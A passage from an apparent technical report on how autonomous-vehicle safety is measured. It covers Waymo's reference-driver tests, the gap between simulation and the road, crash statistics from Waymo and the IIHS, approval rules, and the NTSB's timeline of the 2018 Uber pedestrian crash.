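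Neither row shows how many deaths Waymo's cars would prevent overall. Human drivers failed in every case, and the study includes none of the far more common situations that people handle safely but a driving system might not. The reconstructions also depend on police reports, which don't fully describe the last few seconds before a crash. Outsiders can look up the crashes but can't rerun the simulations without Waymo's software.

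### An attentive human driver as the standard

People would also avoid many of those 39 crashes if they could try again, since some of the original drivers were probably distracted or slow to react. It is fairer to compare Waymo's system with an attentive driver, as Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022) did in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*.

Their reference driver is a computer model called NIEON, short for "non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict". It represents a driver who is never drunk, tired or looking at a phone, but who still needs time to react. *Modeling road user response timing in naturalistic traffic conflicts* (Engström, Liu and colleagues, 2024) explains the idea behind its reaction time. A driver expects another road user to behave in a certain way, and responds once there is enough evidence that the expectation was wrong. The reaction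 time therefore depends on how the situation develops. A vehicle that swerves suddenly into the lane provides that evidence sooner than one that drifts across.

The tests cover conflicts that somebody else starts and that need urgent action. Kusano and colleagues drew the scenarios from human crash data, Waymo's own driving, and experts' knowledge of the system and its operating domain. They built the simulations from recordings made on a test track or public roads, or from artificial sensor data. They compared Waymo's system with the reference driver on the number of collisions and the risk of serious injury. They applied the method to Waymo's driverless services in San Francisco and Phoenix.

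As in Xiao and colleagues' method, a collision that the reference driver could not have avoided is weak evidence against the car, so this standard is more sensible than requiring no collisions. It is also stricter than requiring the car to match the average human driver, who sometimes looks away. But it covers only the car's response to dangers that others create, so it can't show how often the car creates danger itself.

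Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2022) applied the same standard to reconstructed fatal crashes in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System Using a Human Driver Behavior Reference Model in Reconstructed Fatal Collisions*. With Waymo's system as the responding driver, 75% of the crashes no longer happened and the risk of serious injury fell by 93%, compared with 62.5% and 84% for the reference driver. An attentive person would therefore have avoided most of these crashes too, and Waymo's advantage over that person is much smaller than the 82% in the earlier study might suggest. The comparison also rests on very few cases. The shares of crashes avoided equal 6/8 and 5/8, so the number of crashes must be a multiple of eight. A set drawn from the earlier study, which had only 39 responding drivers, could have included at most 32 crashes, so the two drivers' results differ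 by at most four crashes.

Waymo chose the scenarios, built the reference driver, ran the simulations and decided what counted as acceptable. Outsiders can check only the reasoning and the published totals, though Waymo's control of the tests doesn't make the results wrong. According to Liu and colleagues, Waymo's 2023 account of its wider safety approach lists dangerous driving behaviour as one of three kinds of hazard, alongside hazards in the system's design and in daily operation. They also find that the details of companies' test protocols are still largely inaccessible to the public.

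Waymo has also changed its software and expanded to more cities since 2022, so the published scores are for an older driving system in fewer places. An independent laboratory could apply the reference driver to a current car in scenarios that the laboratory chose. It would need either access to the software or a track, as with the Tesla, and far more than ten cases.

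## How well simulation matches the road

Most of the results so far come from simulators, including the estimate that Autoware crashes about 1,000 times as often as people. These results apply to real cars only if the driving system behaves in the simulator as it does on the road. Engineers call the difference between the two behaviors the sim-to-real gap.

*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies of the gap between simulation and the road and describes two ways it can mislead testers. If the simulator is easier than the road, the car passes tests that it would fail in reality, which gives false confidence. If the simulator creates difficulties that the road doesn't have, false alarms lead engineers to spend time on crashes that would never happen. The two errors can also cancel out, so that the simulated crash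 rate looks right even though the simulated crashes differ from those that would happen on the road.

Simulation errors come from sensor input, the behaviour of other road users, and the car's own motion and timing. In the formula for the crash rate, unrealistic behaviour by other road users mainly distorts $P(x)$, how often each scenario occurs. Errors in sensor input, motion or timing distort $P(\text{crash} \mid x)$, the car's chance of crashing in a given scenario.

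### Sensor input

A sensor simulator generates artificial camera images and lidar measurements, which the car's own perception software processes. This tests the whole driving system but requires accurate models of light, materials and weather. Engineers from several companies interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026) said that lighting, shadows and sensor behaviour are costly or difficult to reproduce.

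A perception error model leaves out the images and simulates the detector's mistakes instead. *Approaches to Analysis and Design of AI-Based Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) writes it as

$$\text{PEM}(W) = W + \varepsilon$$

where $W$ is the true state of the surroundings and $\varepsilon$ is the error that sensing and perception add. The planner receives the sum. The paper concentrates on three common kinds of error: random jumps, measurement noise and a bounded bias. For a van 20 metres ahead, noise might move the reported distance between 19.5 and 20.5 metres, a bias might add a metre to every reading, and a jump might suddenly put the van somewhere else.

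To build such a model, testers run the real detector on recorded drives and compare its output with the true positions. They need to do this separately for near, distant and partly hidden objects, because detectors make different mistakes in each case. The model takes much less computing power to run than a sensor simulator, but it can't include mistakes that occur only in situations missing from the recordings.

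The timing of a detector's mistakes matters as much as their number. Suppose a detector processes ten frames a second and misses the vehicle ahead in 5% of them. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing the vehicle for a whole second is $0.05^{10}$, or about one in ten trillion. Real misses tend to persist, because the glare or obstruction that caused one is usually still there a tenth of a second later. If each miss has a 90% chance of leading to another, the chance rises to $0.05 \times 0.9^9$, or about 2%. The detection rate is 95% in both cases, so a tester who checked only that rate could simulate independent misses and badly underestimate the crash rate.

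Testers usually check a sensor simulator by running the same detector on a real scene and its artificial copy, then comparing the results. Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* that matching output is not enough, because the detector may rely on different evidence in the two scenes. For example, it might recognise a real pedestrian by the outline of the body and an artificial one by an unusually sharp shadow. The results would then agree in sunlight but diverge under cloud, when the shadow disappears.

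Safaei and colleagues compared ten image generators on paired real and artificial street scenes, using three perception systems. How realistic the images looked and whether a system's output matched across the two scenes were both at most weakly related to whether the system relied on the same evidence in each. This weakens the case for accepting a simulator because its images look right, though it doesn't show how often relying on different evidence would cause a crash.

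Researchers usually run few tests with real sensors. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) covers 10,782 simulated scenarios and a limited set of experiments with a physical vehicle. Perception also got worse in the physical experiments, as the researchers expected from the simulations. That supports the direction of the simulated effects, but estimating a crash rate also requires knowing their size.

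### Other road users

Testers program simulated drivers with fixed rules, train them on recorded traffic, or combine the two. They can compare the simulated drivers' speeds, gaps and paths with recordings of real traffic, but the recordings contain hardly any of the rare mistakes that cause crashes.

Liu and colleagues therefore used Michigan crash records to tune how often their simulated drivers overlook another vehicle. Let $R_k$ be the recorded frequency of crash type $k$, and let $A_{k,i}$ be the contribution of human error $i$ to that type. The program multiplies the probability of each error by a factor $I_i$, and chooses the factors that minimise the total mismatch:

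$$\min_{I} \sum_k \Big| \sum_i A_{k,i}\, I_i - R_k \Big| \quad \text{with } 0.5 < I_i < 2$$

If one kind of lapse causes 0.8 rear-end crashes per million miles in the simulator, compared with 1.2 in the records, the program makes that lapse 1.5 times as likely (assuming it causes no other type of crash). The formula treats crashes as proportional to lapses, which is accurate only for small changes, so the researchers rerun the simulated traffic and recalculate after each adjustment.

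The tuned traffic had 2.93 crashes per million miles, against 3.00 in the records. This shows that the tuning worked, but it doesn't independently validate the simulated drivers, because the researchers had adjusted them to fit crash records. An independent check would need data not used in the tuning, which are hard to get for this simulator because it reproduces Mcity, a closed test track without everyday traffic. Liu and colleagues had no real data to compare with its traffic density, speeds or waiting times at lights.

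Even a perfect match with human crash records would leave open how these drivers react to a driverless car. Suppose people brake hard once every 1,000 miles and gently 100 times. A tester could explain rear-end crashes in two ways:

- **Short lapses.** The driver behind crashes only when a lapse coincides with hard braking. A chance of 1.2 in 1,000 per hard braking gives 1.2 crashes per million miles.
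- **Long lapses.** The driver behind can crash after any braking, hard or gentle. A chance of 1.2 in 101,000 per braking also gives 1.2 crashes per million miles.

Both models fit the crash records perfectly, but they give different results when the car in front is a driverless one that brakes hard three times as often as people do. In the model with short lapses, the driverless car is hit from behind 3.6 times per million miles. In the model with long lapses, the rate barely changes, at 1.22. Testers can't determine which result is right from crash records of human traffic, but they could from recordings of people following driverless cars, especially if those included near misses. The choice of model matters when testing a system like Autoware, which sometimes stops completely after another car cuts in.

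### Vehicle motion and timing

A simulator calculates the car's motion from equations for its tyres, brakes, steering and motor. Testers can check the equations by sending the same commands to a real car and its simulated copy and comparing how they move.

Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, compared a small robotic car on an indoor track with its simulated version. In right turns, the simulated turning radius was 0.16 metres smaller than the real radius of 1.14 metres. In left turns, it was 0.81 metres smaller than the real radius of 1.79 metres. The researchers suspect that the simulated car was calibrated on right turns and that nobody noticed the real one steered unevenly. Braking distances were closer, differing by an average of 2 centimetres in 18.

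Software delays matter too. One engineer interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* said that a neural network may behave differently after developers convert it to run on the car's computer, which has less capacity than their development machines. Lambertenghi and colleagues found that only two of the 235 studies in the 2026 review modelled such computing delays.

An extra tenth of a second of braking delay can determine whether a car crashes. In the cut-in with a gap of 10 metres and a speed difference of 10 metres per second, a car that can brake at 7 metres per second squared avoids the collision if its brakes act after 0.2 seconds, because it needs to brake at only 6.25. If they act after 0.3 seconds, it needs 7.14 and crashes. In the milder cut-in, with a gap of 20 metres and a speed difference of 5 metres per second, the same extra delay raises the required braking only from 0.66 to 0.68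 metres per second squared.

Nearly all driving resembles the milder case, so comparing ordinary journeys would hardly reveal the error. The crash rate would still be wrong, because it depends on cases near the limit.

### The same scenarios in simulation and reality

Researchers have to run the same scenarios both ways to find out whether these errors change test results. In the main part of their 2025 experiment, Lambertenghi and colleagues had the small car follow a lane and avoid obstacles. They tested two driving systems: a neural network that steers directly from camera images, and a system that uses a depth sensor and has separate perception and planning software.

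Each system drove in full simulation and in reality. The researchers also tried two mixtures. In one, a real car drove on simulated sensor input alone. In the other, called mixed reality, they added virtual objects to the real car's sensor data. The table shows how many runs ended with the car hitting an obstacle or leaving its lane.

| System and course | Reality | Simulation | Real car, simulated sensors | Mixed reality |
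|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, easy obstacles | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera, hard obstacles | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 |
| Depth sensor, easy obstacles | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Depth sensor, hard obstacles | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Depth sensor, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 0 of 3 |

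The real car failed in 7 of 29 runs and the simulated car in 5 of 29. Although these totals are close, the simulator reproduced none of the real failures, and all five of its own were false alarms. This is a good reason to distrust a matching crash rate when nobody has compared the individual crashes.

Sensor input seems to have caused most of the disagreement. Putting a real car on the track didn't help the camera system while its images were still simulated. The system had learned to drive only from real images, which may be why it failed on simulated ones. For the depth-sensor system, the researchers repeated the hard course but gave the planner the true positions of the obstacles. All eight real runs and all eight simulated runs then succeeded, and the distance between the real and simulated paths fell from 1.37 to 0.25 metres.

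The numbers are so small that, even if the depth-sensor system failed equally often in both settings, there would be about a 4% chance that all four failures on the hard course fell among the real runs. Results from a small car indoors also may not carry over to a full-sized car in traffic. A desktop computer ran the driving software in every setting, so the comparison left out the delays of an onboard computer.

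Mixed-reality tests produced the same number of failures as real tests on every course, which is encouraging for track tests with virtual traffic. But the mixed-reality tests used the car's real sensors, while the Michigan track tests of Autoware bypassed perception and so removed the source of error that mattered most in this comparison.

Few studies check whether simulation and reality agree on crashes. Of the 235 studies in the 2026 review by Lambertenghi and colleagues, 132 directly compared simulation with matching real data, but only 34 reported a safety outcome such as collisions. Only three measured every step from a simulator error to a wrong result: the output of the sensors or perception software, the driving system's behavior, the vehicle's motion and the safety outcome. The reviewers want future studies to publish results for every combination of passes and failures in simulation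 and reality, and to separate routine scenarios from those near the limit.

Paired runs can also make a modest number of real tests go further. The review points to Sim2Val, a method that uses control variates, a standard statistical technique. In its basic form, the estimate is

$$\hat{\mu} = \bar{y} - \beta\,(\bar{x}_{\text{paired}} - \bar{x}_{\text{all}})$$

Here $\bar{y}$ is the average result of the real tests, $\bar{x}_{\text{paired}}$ is the average result of the same tests in simulation, and $\bar{x}_{\text{all}}$ is the average over a much larger set of simulated tests. The factor $\beta$ reflects how closely real results follow simulated ones. If the real tests happened to be unusually hard, their simulated results will show it, and the formula will lower the estimate.

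With enough simulations, this multiplies the variance by about $1-\rho^2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between real and simulated results. A correlation of 0.9 cuts the number of real tests needed to about a fifth, but a correlation of 0.3 reduces it by only 9%. In the small-car experiment, real and simulated failures never occurred on the same course with the same system, so the simulator would have barely reduced the number of real tests needed.

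### Simulators that generate sensor data

Some newer simulators use a world model, a neural network that generates what the sensors would show as a scene develops. Waymo (2026) announced one, the Waymo World Model, in February 2026. It is based on Genie 3, a general-purpose world model that Google DeepMind trained on a very large collection of videos. Waymo trained Genie 3 further to produce lidar data as well as camera images, in the form that its cars' sensors would record.

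Engineers can control the simulation by changing how the car drives, rearranging the roads, traffic lights and other road users, or describing in words what they want, such as snow or nightfall. The model can also turn an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation with camera and lidar data.

Engineers can change how the car drives in simulation to test, for instance, whether it could safely have gone ahead when it gave way. This is hard with simulators that only reconstruct recorded drives, because their images break down visibly when the car moves too far from its original path. Waymo's model generates what the cameras didn't record, which makes it more flexible but its errors harder to notice. If a lorry hid part of the street during the recorded drive, the generated street behind it may look natural but lack a parked car that was really there.

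Waymo's announcement shows clips of a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac and an elephant on the road, but it gives no accuracy figures. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* noted the lack of benchmark results and independent evaluations. Waymo may have checked the model internally, but outsiders can't tell how closely its output matches real sensor data.

A simulated elephant can look plausible and still have the wrong lidar signal. Ordinary videos show how elephants look and move but contain no lidar measurements, so the model has to infer the signal from what it has learned about other objects. If the simulated elephant reflects the laser better than a real one, the car will detect it too early in simulation and seem safer than it is. Waymo could check the simulated signal by driving a car past a real elephant.

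Checking the tornado would be much harder. The simulator would need to model correctly how dust scatters laser light, how debris moves and how strongly the wind pushes the car. A clip could look convincing even if all three were wrong, and a plausibility filter like the one in WM-Cov might well accept it.

For more ordinary scenes, Waymo could take recorded drives, hide the lidar data, have the model generate lidar data from the camera images, and compare the generated data with the real data. It could also check whether the driving system makes the same decisions with both. Good results would justify more trust in generated city streets, but they would be only indirect evidence about generated tornadoes.

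Generated scenes are still useful for finding faults. If a car drives straight at a simulated elephant, engineers have good reason to investigate, even if the simulation is imperfect. A pass is weaker evidence of how the car would behave on the road. Engineers can't use either result to estimate a crash rate unless they also know how often such scenes occur.

### What approval rules ask for

Regulators have begun to require evidence about simulators as well as cars. On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). A manufacturer must show that its system poses no unreasonable safety risk, and the rules for credible testing include the use of validated virtual environments. UN News (2026) reports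 that virtual testing tools must meet "strict credibility criteria".

Officials were still working out how to apply the regulation, UN Regulation 185, after its text was final. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) describes draft guidance on what evidence manufacturers should provide, with revisions due for a meeting in September 2026. An earlier UN regulation, published on EUR-Lex, covers driver-assistance systems in cars whose drivers remain responsible throughout. It has its own annex of principles for assessing the credibility of simulation tools.

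*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the EU's approval procedures and technical specifications for the driving systems of fully automated vehicles. The European Commission's research service, the JRC, has published technical guidance on assessing the credibility of a "virtual testing toolchain", meaning the simulator and the models and software around it.

How accurate a simulation must be is still partly unsettled. In May 2026 a workshop discussed wider use of virtual testing in vehicle approval, and most participants wanted to build on the text for driverless systems. GlobalAutoRegs' *Introduction of Virtual Testing* (2026) lists uncertainties, safety margins and levels of credibility among the points that still needed agreement. Lambertenghi and colleagues call for measurable limits on how far a simulator may differ from reality, based on the specific claim a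 manufacturer wants to support.

Tying the limits to the claim seems right, because a simulator can be good enough for some purposes and not for others. The small car's simulator predicted the depth-sensor system's results on the hard course when the planner was given the obstacles' locations, but not when the car had to detect them itself. A regulator could reasonably have accepted the simulator's results as evidence about the planner but not about the complete car.

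## What the crash records of driverless fleets show

Crash records from cars in service avoid the sim-to-real gap, but they exist only after the public has shared the road with the cars. Waymo is the only US company that publishes enough data to calculate a crash rate.

Waymo's safety data page covers 271.3 million driverless miles in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta through June 2026. Over that distance, its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been at local crash rates.

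| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Crashes at the human rate | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag fired in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Airbag fired in the Waymo (excluding Atlanta) | 13 | 286 | 95% | 92% to 98% |

The counts follow from the rates and percentages that Waymo publishes, and they include crashes that other people caused. The intervals are calculated as if the human rate were exact, which makes little difference because that rate is based on billions of miles.

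The result for serious-injury crashes is the least certain. Waymo classifies these crashes from police reports and marks a case as "unknown" if it can't get the report in time, so the true number may be higher than three. Two more such crashes would lower the reduction to 91%.

The improvement also varies by type of crash. At human rates, the fleet would have had 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but it had 15. The reduction was smaller for rear-end injury crashes, with 88 instead of the expected 169, so these make up nearly half of the fleet's total.

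### Matching the human benchmark

Waymo takes the human crash rate from police records and traffic counts in the counties where its cars drive. It includes only passenger vehicles on the types of road its cars use, and leaves out motorways. It then weights each small area by its own mileage there:

$$r_{\text{human}} = \frac{\sum_i m_i\, r_i}{\sum_i m_i}$$

Here $m_i$ is the distance Waymo's cars drove in area $i$ and $r_i$ is the human crash rate in that area. Suppose people have 6 injury crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs. If they do a quarter of their driving downtown, their average is 3. A robotaxi company that does 80% of its driving downtown would have a benchmark of 5.2.

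Waymo counts crashed vehicles for both its own cars and human drivers, which avoids the possible mismatch in the Autoware comparison. US police recorded 3.3 crashed vehicles but 1.9 crashes per million miles in 2022. Waymo also divides the human injury rate by 0.68, because an estimated 32% of injury crashes go unreported, but it doesn't correct the rates for airbag deployments or serious injuries. The human benchmark isn't matched to the times of day when Waymo's cars drive, because its traffic counts are annual averages.

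### The insurers' study

In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) made a separate comparison for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund. They took the crash reports that companies must file with NHTSA, removed duplicates and incidents that didn't qualify, and read the remaining 736 descriptions. For each, they judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors or company name. They answered yes or maybe for only 22%.

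That left 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles between 2021 and 2024. The crash rate was 68% below the rate for human drivers (interval 60% to 75%), and the injury crash rate was 81% lower. The judgements are subjective, but they replace Waymo's correction for unreported crashes with a different method, and the cars still crashed much less often than human drivers.

Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did. Other drivers also hit Waymo's cars from behind 40% less often, although the uncertainty interval runs from 65% less to 3% more. There is no sign in these figures that cautious braking makes the cars more likely than human drivers to be hit from behind.

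The study does not rely on Waymo's analysis, but its mileage figures and crash descriptions come from the company. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) used a language model to analyse similar descriptions from all companies. In 26 crashes, the recorded damage showed that the automated vehicle had struck the other one, but the model identified this in only seven. Jang attributes the errors to the way companies word their reports. Human readers may be harder to mislead, but they worked from the same kind of text.

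### Why San Francisco matters so much

The two studies' results differ most for San Francisco. Teoh and colleagues found only 35% fewer crashes of all kinds there and 76% fewer injury crashes, whereas Waymo found 90% fewer injury crashes, its best result in any city. The table compares injury crashes per million miles. The last column divides the IIHS human rate by 0.68, as Waymo does with its own human rate.

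| City | Waymo's cars | Waymo's human benchmark | IIHS human rate, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 1.96 |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 2.54 |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 2.09 |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 1.87 |

The benchmarks are nearly the same in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but Waymo's is 3.6 times as high in San Francisco. This is likely because Teoh and colleagues averaged over the whole urban area, while Waymo gives most weight to the streets where its cars drive most. Waymo's approach seems fairer in principle, but it makes the overall reduction in crashes depend heavily on San Francisco, which accounts for over half of the 1,024 expected crashes but only 30% of the miles. With the lower San Francisco benchmark, the overall reduction would be about 71% instead of 82%.

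### Objections and replies

Robotaxis often drive empty, so fewer people are at risk of injury in a crash. Nobody was inside in 31 of the 64 Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted. In Jang's data for all companies, 28% of driverless crashes caused an injury, compared with 44% when the car was occupied and 66% for human drivers. Applying the ratio of 44 to 28 to Waymo's injury crashes would lower the reduction in those crashes from 82% to about 72%. This adjustment is rough because trips with passengers also differ in route and time of day. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone inside or outside the car, and that airbags fire whether or not the car is empty. The reduction in airbag crashes is also 82%, which suggests that empty cars explain only a small part of the reduction in injury crashes.

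The benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so beating it doesn't show that a car drives as well as an attentive person. Waymo says it wants to measure the effect on existing traffic, for which the average driver is the right comparison. It also cites a study with the insurer Swiss Re, covering 25 million miles, in which its cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven cars in general. They had 90% fewer than human-driven cars from the latest model years, so newer safety equipment explains little of the difference.

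*We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) collects further criticisms from researchers. Missy Cummings of George Mason University argued that the figures mean little without details of the remote staff who help the cars. Waymo pointed to an outside audit that found the company's remote assistance followed industry best practice. The audit doesn't separate the software's contribution from the staff's, so the crash rate reflects both.

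Henry Liu, who led the Autoware trial, told Zipper that he had seen no unbiased, transparent analysis. Waymo replied that it publishes its crash and location data. The IIHS study, published six months later, partly addresses Liu's objection but doesn't provide the controlled experiments he also wanted.

Zipper adds that pleasant, convenient robotaxis could increase total driving. Waymo answers that driving would have to rise by over 80% to cancel the safety benefit. If each robotaxi mile replaced a human-driven one, driving would actually have to rise more than fivefold, because the cars have 18% of the human injury crash rate. But every robotaxi mile that replaces train travel adds crash risk.

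### Deaths

Teoh and colleagues counted 4,895 human drivers' vehicles in fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles, excluding motorways. At that rate, human drivers covering Waymo's distance would be in about six:

$$271.3 \times 10^6 \times \frac{4{,}895}{222 \times 10^9} \approx 6$$

Waymo doesn't publish a separate rate for deaths and agrees that it has driven too few miles for one. According to Zipper, Waymo's cars had been in two fatal crashes after about 127 million miles and were not directly responsible for either. Any fatal crashes would be among the three in the most serious category, so the fleet had been in at most three by June 2026, unless one was left out because a police report was missing.

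Three fatal crashes is half the expected number, but a fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would have three or fewer about 15% of the time. By an extension of the $3/p$ rule, Waymo would need to drive about 285 million miles with two fatal crashes, or 351 million with three, to show with 95% confidence that its fatal crash rate is lower than that of human drivers. Phil Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University thinks a clear comparison will take about 2 billion miles.

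Matthew Raifman of the University of California, Berkeley, told Zipper that Waymo's death rate was higher than that of American drivers, who cover about 80 million miles per death. Waymo's cars had been in two fatal crashes in 127 million miles, or one per 64 million. But the national figure counts each death once against the miles of all vehicles, whereas Waymo's counts every fatal crash involving one of its cars. Counted Waymo's way, human drivers in the IIHS data had one fatal crash per 45 million miles, a higher rate than Waymo's. Two crashes are too few to make either comparison conclusive, because they are compatible with a Waymo rate anywhere from a tenth of the human rate to 2.6 times that rate.

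The 95% fall in serious crashes doesn't carry over to deaths either. The two studies together imply that about one in ten of the serious crashes expected of human drivers would be fatal. If Waymo's three serious crashes include both known fatal ones, at least two-thirds of them were fatal. The difference may be chance, but a plausible reason is that even a careful car can be in a deadly crash it didn't cause. In one of the two fatal cases, the Waymo was among the vehicles hit in a seven-car crash.

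### What other companies publish

US companies have to report driverless car crashes but not mileage. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that crash rates therefore can't be calculated for companies other than Waymo. Teoh and colleagues found 50 crashes involving Cruise, which has since closed, and ten involving Zoox that people might have reported to the police, but without mileage nobody can tell which company crashed less often per mile. Crash counts over time are also hard to compare because NHTSA raised the reporting threshold in June 2025, so a company could report fewer crashes without driving any better.

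Jang compares the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage data. Between 2021 and 2024, the share of crashes that involved a single vehicle was 0.19 to 0.56 times as large for driverless cars as for human drivers, depending on the definitions. The share in which one vehicle turned across another's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times as large. This comparison doesn't show whether driverless cars crash less often, because doubling the number of crashes of every type would leave the mix unchanged. The results are also weak evidence about smaller fleets, because Waymo accounts for 79% of the crashes even under the broader definition of driverless.

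### What the totals hide

The 271 million miles cover many versions of Waymo's software. Koopman suggests that companies "reset the odometer" after major updates. Waymo argues that smaller groups of miles would give less certain results, and it relies on separate checks before each release. Both points are reasonable, but a crash rate calculated over all the miles changes very slowly when a new fault appears. If an update doubled the injury crash rate for 10 million miles, it would add about seven crashes and lower the overall reduction from 82.1% to 81.4%.

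A cumulative total can also hide improvement. According to Waymo's page, its cars had 34 airbag crashes in an earlier 71.1 million miles, or 0.48 per million. Subtracting these from the current total leaves 46 in the next 200 million miles, or 0.23 per million. The rate has roughly halved, though changes in where the cars drive may explain part of the drop.

New cities add little to the total. Atlanta accounts for only 8.6 million miles and seven injury crashes, and the page has no figures for the newest cities. The comparison also excludes motorways, where Waymo says its mileage is still too limited. Waymo's best evidence therefore does not cover a high-speed cut-in like the one used throughout this report.

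Crash counts also miss dangerous behaviour that ends without contact. Zipper describes Waymo cars driving into flood water and past stopped school buses; the school bus incidents led to a recall. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo cars stopped and blocked major intersections. Crash statistics include collisions with a stopped Waymo but not the delay to an ambulance that can't get past it.

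### Do most crashes happen in ordinary conditions?

Liu and colleagues support their tests of basic driving skills with the finding that over 90% of driverless-car crashes involve no unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. If that is right, testers may be putting too much effort into rare cases.

They cite Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024), *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents*, which compared 2,100 crashes of automated vehicles with about 35,000 of human-driven ones. The paper doesn't state the 90% figure. It reports that about 5% of the automated vehicles' crashes happened near work zones or earlier incidents and 1.8% involved inattention or poor driving. Subtracting both from 100% leaves about 93%, which is probably where the claim comes from.

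The figure is only partly about driverless cars. Of the 2,100 crashes, 1,001 involved driver-assistance systems that a person must supervise. The rest involved vehicles built to drive themselves, though a person was driving in about 44% of their rear-end crashes. "Ordinary" also has a narrow meaning here, since 11% of the 2,100 crashes happened in rain.

Even an accurate figure of 93% would not show that unusual conditions are safe, because most driving also happens in ordinary conditions. If work zones and earlier incidents made up 1% of miles and 5% of crashes, a mile there would be about five times as dangerous as a mile elsewhere.

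A rare scenario can also happen on an ordinary road. A vehicle that cuts in 10 metres ahead at a closing speed of 10 metres per second is a rare and severe test, even on a dry street at noon. The 93% would include any resulting crash, so the figure doesn't contradict the curse of rarity.

Liu and colleagues still seem right on the narrower point that testers should check basic skills as well as extreme cases. Their trial is better evidence for this than the 90% figure, because Autoware usually failed even the low-risk cases that involved a pedestrian away from a crossing.

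### Finding new test cases on the road

Companies also use their fleets' driving to find new test cases. Waymo's cars cover millions of miles a week, so a situation that occurs once in a million miles comes up several times a week. In event mining, software searches the recordings for signs of trouble, such as hard braking, a small gap, a call for remote help or a pedestrian doing something the car's software had predicted was very unlikely. Engineers discard the false alarms and rebuild the useful events in closed-loop simulation. They can then vary the speeds and gaps, and run the same cases on every new software version.

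Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* describes two events from Waymo's videos. A pedestrian ran out from behind a parked car, and a cyclist crossed against a red light at night. The cars avoided both people, so neither event appears in the crash statistics, but the cars might have hit them if they had braked slightly later.

Because the fleet records its mileage, engineers can also estimate how common an event is. Thirty severe cut-ins in 10 million miles would give a rate of three per million miles, which importance sampling could use as a natural probability. This works only if the search finds nearly all such events. If a car fails to detect a pedestrian who steps back just in time, it may neither brake nor record a small gap, so the search may miss the event. Running a slower but more accurate detector on the stored sensor data can reveal some of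 these cases.

Shadow mode tests software before it controls a car. While a person drives, the new software receives the car's sensor data and computes what it would do, but the car doesn't carry out those actions. If a van starts to cut in and the driver brakes when the software would have held its speed, the system flags the recording for review. An engineer then has to decide which response was better, because the software may be at fault or the driver may have braked unnecessarily.

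Shadow mode can't show what would have happened if the software had been driving. Once the driver brakes, the gap to the van grows, and the software makes its next decision from a safer position than if it had held speed. Log replay has a similar weakness, so engineers need closed-loop simulation to find out whether holding speed would have led to a crash. Shadow mode also flags only disagreements between the software and the driver, so engineers need other tests to find mistakes that both make.

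## What recalls and crash investigations reveal about missed scenarios

Unlike someone calculating a crash rate, which combines many events, an investigator uses the car's recordings to trace one event back to the decision that failed. The investigator can then ask whether anyone could have foreseen the situation and whether a test could have included it.

### A pedestrian pushing a bicycle

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car run by the ride-hailing company Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. The safety operator at the wheel was looking at a phone. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates major transport accidents in the US, published an account of the last few seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*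 (2019).

| Seconds before impact | Speed | What the driving system did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 mph | Detected Herzberg by radar and labelled her a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | 45 mph | Switched between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | 45 mph | Labelled her a bicycle |
| 1.5 | 44 mph | Returned to "other" and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43 mph | Found her in its path and began a one-second wait |
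| 0.2 | 40 mph | Sounded a warning and began to slow gently |
| 0 | 39 mph | Hit her |

The sensors detected the woman in plenty of time, but the software failed to predict her path. It could label someone a pedestrian only near a crossing. Each time her label changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions, so it never had a long enough track to show that she was walking across the road.

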